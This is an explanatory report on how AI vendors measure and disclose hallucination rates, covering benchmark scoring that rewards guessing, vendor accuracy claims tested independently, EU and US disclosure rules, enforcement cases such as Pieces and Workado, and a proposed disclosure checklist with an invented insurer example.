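OpenAI's card reported the most. On prompts that resembled real ChatGPT use, with web search on, GPT-5 with thinking got 4.5% of its factual claims wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. On SimpleQA, a set of short and deliberately hard questions, it answered 40% wrongly without search. The card called both the 4.5% and the 40% a hallucination rate, so a buyer needs the details behind each figure.

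OpenAI also put relative figures first. It reported that GPT-5 with thinking had an error rate 65% lower than o3, an earlier model. The share of claims with an error fell from 12.7% to 4.5%, but a fall from 60% to 21% would also be a 65% reduction. The 4.5% figure also depends on a grading model whose verdicts on individual claims matched people's only 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and thought its grader was right more often than the people, but an error rate of a few per cent is hard to measure with such a grader.

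Google reported a single figure of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the same test. The other 27.9% could have been wrong answers or refusals to answer, a difference that matters to buyers. Artificial Analysis' own test suggests that most were wrong answers, since the model had a hallucination rate of 88% on it.

Readers can compute all three error rates from Anthropic's separate counts. But the company's questions tested what the model remembers, so the insurer would learn little from them about answers based on its booklets. Omitting calibration figures is a step back from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 report plotted the model's confidence against its accuracy.

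### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps hallucinations persist after training. If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing scores better however small p is. A model that guessed the birthdays of 365 strangers would, on average, gain one point and give 364 wrong answers. Vendors that use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses when it is uncertain.

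OpenAI published a real case alongside the paper, with results on SimpleQA:

| | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, though it might still score a fluent wrong answer higher.

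They propose that each question should state a confidence target t. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). This is the insurer's break-even rule with the threshold chosen first and the penalty worked out from it, so answering pays only if p is above t. For the two invented models, the totals are:

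| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 600 | 650 |
| 50% | 1 | 500 | 400 |
| 75% | 3 | 300 | −100 |
| 90% | 9 | −300 | −1,600 |

A scores higher at any target above 25%. At 90%, both would have scored higher by declining every question, though a model given the target would presumably decline more often than these two did. The target can also change which of two real models scores higher. Claude Fable 5.2 beats Gemini 4 Carbon (high) on AA-Omniscience with a penalty of 1, but Carbon leads at targets above roughly 75%.

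Kalai and colleagues want confidence targets added to the benchmarks that vendors already compete on. They argue that a few extra hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

#### Objections

Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, objected in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that many users would switch to a more confident rival if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30% of questions. He added that estimating confidence well takes extra computing. His objection about users seems right for casual users, and it explains why a vendor might hesitate. It is weaker for the insurer, which loses money on wrong answers and can choose its own threshold.

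Penalties also magnify marking errors. At a 90% target, a right answer marked wrong scores −9 instead of +1. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines the rest. If 1% of its right answers are marked wrong, its score drops from 800 to 720, compared with a drop of 8 points under ordinary marking. A benchmark with high targets therefore needs a much more accurate answer key than most benchmarks have.

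A target also can't make a model's confidence accurate. A model that is 95% sure of an outdated £250 excess will answer at a 90% target and lose nine points every time. The penalty is useful because it exposes the problem in the score, but the model still needs better information to fix it. Long answers are also hard to score, because an answer with nine true claims and one false one is neither right, wrong nor a refusal. Kalai and colleagues concede that open-ended text does not fit their scheme neatly.

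#### Have benchmarks changed?

Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers or let models decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience two months after the paper and also criticized scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Its net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which amounts to a fixed confidence threshold of 50% for answering. The company's newer index for decision models includes a multiple-choice test with an option to decline.

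General rankings have changed less. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations that vendors and journalists often quote. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Another 10% comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard questions. Models are prompted to give a confidence score on these questions, but the index counts only whether the answer is right, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer.

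Even 5% can affect a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rise, under the previous version of the index, partly down to fewer hallucinations. But the choice of denominator has an odd effect at the top of the table. Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% right and 12% wrong, gets

0.10 × 79 + 0.05 × (100 − 57.1) = 10.04 points

from AA-Omniscience. Now suppose it learned to answer correctly another 1% of questions that it currently declines. Accuracy would rise to 80% and wrong answers would stay at 12%, but the hallucination rate would go up to 12/20, or 60%. The total would be 8 + 2 = 10.00 points. The model would know more, make no more errors and score slightly lower. If the index used wrong answers as a share of all questions, this could not happen.

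### Vendors' claims and independent tests

The best-known independent check of a vendor's accuracy claim is *Hallucination-Free?*, released in 2024 and published in a journal the following year. In it, Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested LexisNexis's promise to lawyers that its legal research product, Lexis+ AI, provided "hallucination-free" linked citations. They wrote roughly 200 legal questions, registered their plan in advance, and marked the answers by hand. Some questions asked for ordinary research, some depended on a date or jurisdiction, and some rested on a false premise.

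"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted a response as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 23%. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on about 33%. Both did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, which hallucinated on 43%.

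LexisNexis described its linked citations as "hallucination-free", so its claim and the finding were not strictly about the same thing. A link can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it is attached to, and a buyer who took the phrase to describe the answers would have been badly misled.

Comparisons between products also depend on whether incomplete answers, such as refusals, are counted. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. Excluding incomplete answers, the hallucination rate was roughly a fifth for Lexis+ AI and more than two fifths for Ask Practical Law AI.

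Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests of the Westlaw product showed about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask. The Stanford team had found 42%. Both figures could be correct, since the team had deliberately included hard questions and questions with false premises, which may be rare in practice. Without the vendor's questions and marking rules, outsiders could not tell how much of the gap came from the mix of questions and how much from lenient marking. The insurer would face the same problem with any vendor that quoted results on "typical customer queries".

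Later tests are harder to compare with a specific vendor promise. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The scores gave credit for good sources and for suiting the reply to its reader as well as for accuracy, so they are not percentages of correct answers. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test could not show whether the products Stanford had examined had improved.

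Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is a newer test with stricter marking, which Artificial Analysis runs on 120 private legal tasks in 24 practice areas. It checks each piece of work against the task's source documents and gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. This is close to the insurer's rule that one false claim makes an answer wrong. However, Artificial Analysis built this version with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, and it tests general AI agents on Harvey's tasks. The test can help a law firm choose a model, but checking a vendor's promises about a research product still requires testing that product.

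Any such test should count citation errors separately. Voss describes an October 2026 comparison of AI platforms by the marketing firm First Page Sage, in which the three lowest-ranked platforms had a higher error rate for citations than for answers overall. Customers who checked a doubtful answer on those platforms by opening its source would have been relying on the less reliable part of the output.

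## What vendors should disclose

Buyers can compare two error rates only if both vendors explain what they counted, on which product and on which questions. The law requires some of this disclosure, mostly for uses where a mistake could do serious harm. The rest depends on standards, contracts and the vendors' own choices. Regulators have also acted against unsupported accuracy claims.

### The EU's AI Act

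The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these systems, which also include AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to declare the system's accuracy levels and "the relevant accuracy metrics" in its instructions for use.

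The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page adds more to those instructions:

- the accuracy that customers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- when appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups of people, and information about the test data
- where applicable, information that helps customers interpret the output
- the measures for human oversight
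- any changes that the provider had already planned at the first official assessment
- maintenance, including software updates, and where relevant how to collect and read the system's logs

Neither article names a metric. Article 15 only tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. A provider could therefore declare 95% accuracy on a measure it chose itself. The Act's preamble urges providers to keep the information free of "misunderstandings or misleading statements", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, but the preamble is not binding.

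The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. A system on the market before its start date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that launches a system in November 2027 may therefore be able to sell the same design for years without declaring its accuracy.

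The insurer's assistant would probably not count as high-risk even if the insurer served customers in the EU. The Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not answers to questions about a home policy. The insurer would have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, but it would not have to tell them how often the assistant is wrong.

Companies that provide general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have had a separate duty since August 2025. They must give firms that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The documentation must include, among other things, the model's architecture, its licence and the size of input it accepts, but it need not include an error rate. The 2026 amendment did not suspend this duty, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter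 into Force*.

### US procurement and health software

The US has no equivalent general law, but federal agencies can set conditions when they buy. A July 2025 executive order, aimed mainly at political bias, required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask vendors for a model or system card, an acceptable use policy, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency could meet these terms even if the card gave only benchmark scores.

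In January 2024, the US health department published a rule requiring developers of certified health-record software to show users how they had validated the predictive tools they supplied, how well those tools performed and how often they would be updated. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping these requirements. A hospital should check which version of the rule is in force, but it can ask for the same information in its contract either way.

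### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is also 1 per 100,000.

In a September 2024 press release, the Texas Attorney General said the state's investigation had found that these figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. The release does not include an error rate calculated by the state.

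Even if the figures were right, a hospital could not have interpreted them without knowing what the company counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is a share of summaries, fewer than about 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it is a share of statements, and each summary makes 20 (an invented figure), there could have been over 1,000 severe hallucinations. The hospital would also need to know which errors count as severe, who checked for them, and how many summaries they checked, because it takes about 300,000 checked summaries without an error to support such a rate.

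Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a formal promise to the state. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review, but Pieces paid none. It must now do the following:

- When it advertises a metric, it must clearly disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that it can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the claim.
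- It must not make unsupported claims about its products' accuracy, or about how it tests and monitors them.
- It must tell customers about known risks and limitations, the intended use, the kinds of data and models behind the product, and misuses that make errors more likely.
- It must give customers what they need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy".
- It must disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse its products.

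The agreement lasts five years, but Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the state can end it after one year on request. In the journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company denies any wrongdoing and stands by its hallucination rate. It also objects that the state's announcement raised doubts about safety, although the agreement concerns only how the company reported hallucinations. Pieces said that its severity scale came from an independently developed system and that the industry has no shared scale for clinical summaries.

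Vendors share no scale for rating the severity of errors, so it is more important for each to publish its own. Suppose the insurer called an error severe only if it could cost a customer more than £500. (All figures for the insurer are invented.) If 4 of the 55 errors in its 200 marked answers met that definition, it could advertise a severe error rate of 2% for an assistant that is wrong 27.5% of the time. A customer who saw only the 2% would be badly misled.

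### Federal cases and liability for wrong answers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, and it has treated unsupported accuracy claims as deceptive. In April 2025 it acted against Workado for advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. Independent tests on general text had found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. According to the FTC, the model behind the tool had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado sold it for all kinds of text. The order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. In an earlier case, the FTC objected that DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's.

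In October 2026 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Curi reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026). The demands also cover marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Axios's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The inquiry could therefore cover accuracy claims, but it reportedly focuses on incidents and safeguards.

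Courts have also considered who is responsible when an answer is wrong. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. Two publishers had found that a search for one of their names with the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began with "Yes" and linked them to dubious business practices. The summary had mixed them up with other companies, and its first listed source, a law firm's article, did not mention the publishers.

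In LG München I (2026), Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the summary was Google's own statement because it drew conclusions that none of the linked pages contained. The court said Google could have compared the summary with its sources but did not, even after the publishers complained. It was expecting a groundedness check, as described for the insurer's assistant.

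The court also said the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link, which is a good argument against relying on a general notice that "AI can make mistakes". The judges noted that the summary gave no sign of being unreliable, so a court might treat a specific warning beside the claim differently. The court banned most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

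The Munich case was about harm to companies named in an answer, so a small Canadian case from 2024 is closer to the insurer's situation. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although another page on the airline's website said he could not. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate him and rejected its argument that he could have found the right answer on the other page. By the same reasoning, if the assistant told a customer to expect an excess of £250, the customer might not have to accept £400 just because the online booklet gave that figure.

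A published error rate mainly helps buyers decide, before anyone is harmed, which tasks the product can safely do. It would probably not have protected either company, because publishing the rate does not correct a particular wrong answer.

### Eleven things to disclose

In the table, "required" means the AI Act will require the item for high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. "Recommended" means NIST, the US standards institute, advises it in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) or its later advice on AI testing. "Proposed" means the item goes beyond both the Act and NIST's advice.

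| Item | What a buyer cannot judge without it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an error | Whether the rate counts every wrong claim or only severe ones, and what it is a share of | Required |
| Product and snapshot tested | Whether the results apply to the product on sale | Product required, snapshot proposed |
| Questions and labelling | Whether the questions resemble the buyer's own, and how reliable the marks are | Recommended |
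| Scoring method and number of samples | What each score costs, and which errors it tends to miss | Proposed |
| Discrimination and calibration | Whether low scores pick out the wrong answers, and whether 0.9 means 90% | Proposed |
| Error margins | Whether a gap between two products could be luck | Recommended |
| Threshold and coverage | Whether the error rate is low only because the product withholds most answers | Proposed |
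| Known weak areas | Which questions should go to a person | Required |
| Handling of doubtful answers | Whether the customer gets a person, another search or nothing | Human oversight required, the rest proposed |
| Notice of changes | When the old results stop applying | Planned changes required, the rest proposed |
| Correction of past errors | Whether people who received a wrong answer will hear about it | Recommended |

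The most useful disclosure for discrimination and calibration is a table showing the number of right and wrong answers at each score. A buyer can use it to calculate every summary measure and work out the effect of a different threshold. None of the three system cards from late 2025 gave calibration figures for factual answers, so this table would go beyond what the largest vendors were publishing then.

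Vendors should include numbers when they list a model's weak areas. A buyer can use a result such as "25 of 50 questions about storm damage were right" to decide which questions to send to staff. "Performance may vary on complex questions" doesn't help with that decision because it would be true of any product. Vendors should also report errors that the model repeats every time, because a buyer who relies on resampling will not see them.

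The Act's rule on changes covers only changes the provider had planned by the first assessment. Faults in serving software are unplanned, so customers need prompt notice of them, including the dates, the models affected and the share of requests involved. Anthropic published this kind of information about its faults of August and September 2025, which shows that a large vendor can do it.

To find and correct past errors, the service needs a log of each question and answer, the model snapshot that produced the answer, and the documents it used. If the insurer learns that an old booklet stayed in the document store for 12 days, it can use the log to list the answers that drew on that booklet. Customers may have already acted on those answers, so fixing the assistant does not fully correct the error.

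#### Putting the items in a contract

Buyers can send every bidder the same list and make the answers part of the contract without waiting for legislation. Kelley Drye suggests using the terms of the Pieces settlement as questions for vendors. Buyers should also reserve the right to test the product on their own questions and to see the logs.

A contract that sets a minimum accuracy needs to state a margin for sampling error. If the contract requires 70% and the assistant's true accuracy is 72.5%, it would score below 70% on a test of 200 questions about one time in five. The insurer could agree that the supplier is in breach only if the whole 95% interval lies below 70%, which happens when 127 or fewer of the 200 answers are right. That rule protects the supplier from being found in breach by chance, but it is slow to catch small declines. A larger test would reduce both the risk of a mistaken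 breach and the delay in catching declines.

### A specimen for the insurer's assistant

The insurer could publish the following page. Every entry is invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Definition of an error | An answer is wrong if any claim in it disagrees with the policy wording in force that day. Awkward phrasing is not an error. |
| Product and snapshot tested | Website assistant, release of 1 October 2026, with a fixed snapshot of its model. We tested it through the chat window. |
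| Questions and labelling | 200 questions drawn at random from September's log. Two members of staff marked each answer without seeing its score, and a third settled disagreements. |
| Scoring method and number of samples | One request per question. The model lists possible answers with a probability for each. |
| Discrimination and calibration | Scored 0.95: 90 of 100 right. Scored 0.75: 39 of 60 right. Scored 0.55: 16 of 40 right. AUROC 0.76. |
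| Error margins | All answers: 72.5% right (95% interval 66% to 78%). Answers scored 0.95: 10% wrong (6% to 17%). The intervals would be wider if questions about the same booklet tend to fail together. |
| Threshold and coverage | We release answers scored 0.95, which is half of them. We chose this threshold using the same 200 answers, so the true error rate may be above 10%. |
| Known weak areas | Storm damage: 25 of 50 right, compared with 120 of 150 on other subjects. When we asked each question ten times, 22 of the 55 errors came back every time. |
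| Handling of doubtful answers | Of about 10,000 doubtful answers a month, staff check 5,400. The other customers receive a phone number instead of an answer. |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, with new test results. Notice of any serious fault within two working days. |
| Correction of past errors | From 1 to 12 January 2026, the assistant gave 38 customers the old £250 excess for burst pipes instead of £400. We wrote to all of them. |

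Most customers will not read a page like this, so the chat window needs a shorter version: "About one in ten of these answers is wrong. Check your policy schedule before you rely on an amount." A business buyer or regulator would need the full page. They could see from it that the assistant isn't ready to answer storm questions alone, which they could not tell from the overall accuracy of 72.5%.

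### Objections to disclosure

The specimen makes the insurer look worse to many customers than a rival that published nothing, or only a severe error rate of 2%. The insurer's list of weak areas could also be used as evidence in a lawsuit. These disadvantages are probably the main reason vendors disclose so little voluntarily. Common rules or identical questions to all bidders remove much of the competitive disadvantage, because rivals then have to answer too. The legal risk is harder to remove, but regulators acted against Pieces and Workado over figures that they thought made the companies' products look better than the evidence allowed.

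**Trade secrets.** Most of the eleven items can be disclosed without revealing how a product works, which vendors may raise as a concern. These items describe only what the product does, and any customer could measure them with enough time. The scoring method is more sensitive, but a vendor could keep its prompts and the code that combines the results private and still state that it compares five answers and uses a second model to check them. Test questions drawn from customers' messages should stay private because they contain personal information.

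Vendors have a reasonable case for restricting log-probabilities, which make a model easier to copy. That case does not apply to a table showing how many of 200 marked answers were right at each confidence score, because a rival cannot use those totals to train a model to answer questions. Confidence scores on individual answers reveal a little more. A vendor worried about this can return three broad bands instead of exact scores, provided it publishes how often the answers in each band are right.

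Once a published figure affects sales, vendors have a reason to raise it without improving the product. If a test's questions are public, a vendor can train on them. A vendor can also run many tests and publish only the best result. If the insurer drew ten separate sets of 200 questions and published only its highest score, it would report about 77% on average for an assistant whose true accuracy is 72.5%. Requiring vendors to register their test plans and disclose every test they ran would help, as would testing with questions that only an outsider holds.

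Vendors can also lower their reported error rate by raising the threshold until few errors get through, so they should report error rate and coverage together. The risk of gaming is more a reason to improve disclosure than to withhold it, since a vendor that publishes no method can use the same tricks undetected.

The 33 hours of marking for 200 answers cost about £1,000 at an assumed wage of £30 an hour, and the work must be repeated with every major release. That is little for an insurer with 20,000 questions a month but a lot for a two-person start-up. A small firm can copy some items, such as the snapshot and notice periods, from the vendor of the underlying model, but it must measure accuracy itself because its own instructions and documents affect the answers. A sensible compromise is to let small firms run smaller tests, as long as they publish the wider error margins that result.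 The AI Act similarly sets lower maximum fines for small and medium-sized firms but still requires them to declare the accuracy of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment extended the lower fine limits to firms that have outgrown that category.

#### Confidential access for auditors

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish but still needs checking. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could examine the graded answers, the logs and the record of every test, and could also test the product with questions the vendor has never seen. The auditor would then publish the results, the definitions used and the name of whoever paid for the audit.

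The law already has ways to combine secrecy with checking. When the EU's AI Office investigates a company, the company can see the evidence in the case under negotiated terms that protect other firms' business secrets, and the office must still publish the main content of its decision. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, let courts order a defendant to disclose evidence while protecting its trade secrets. (The rules cover injury and damage to property, so a customer who was only misled about an excess could not use them.)

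One weakness of audits is that the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor. A large buyer could choose the auditor instead, or a trade association could do so and split the cost among its members, which would also help small firms.

The Pieces settlement allows the company to have a metric audited instead of explaining it, which seems too generous. Even if an auditor correctly confirmed that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, a hospital would still not know whether a wrong drug dose counts as severe. Vendors can keep the data behind a figure confidential, but buyers need the definition to use the figure.
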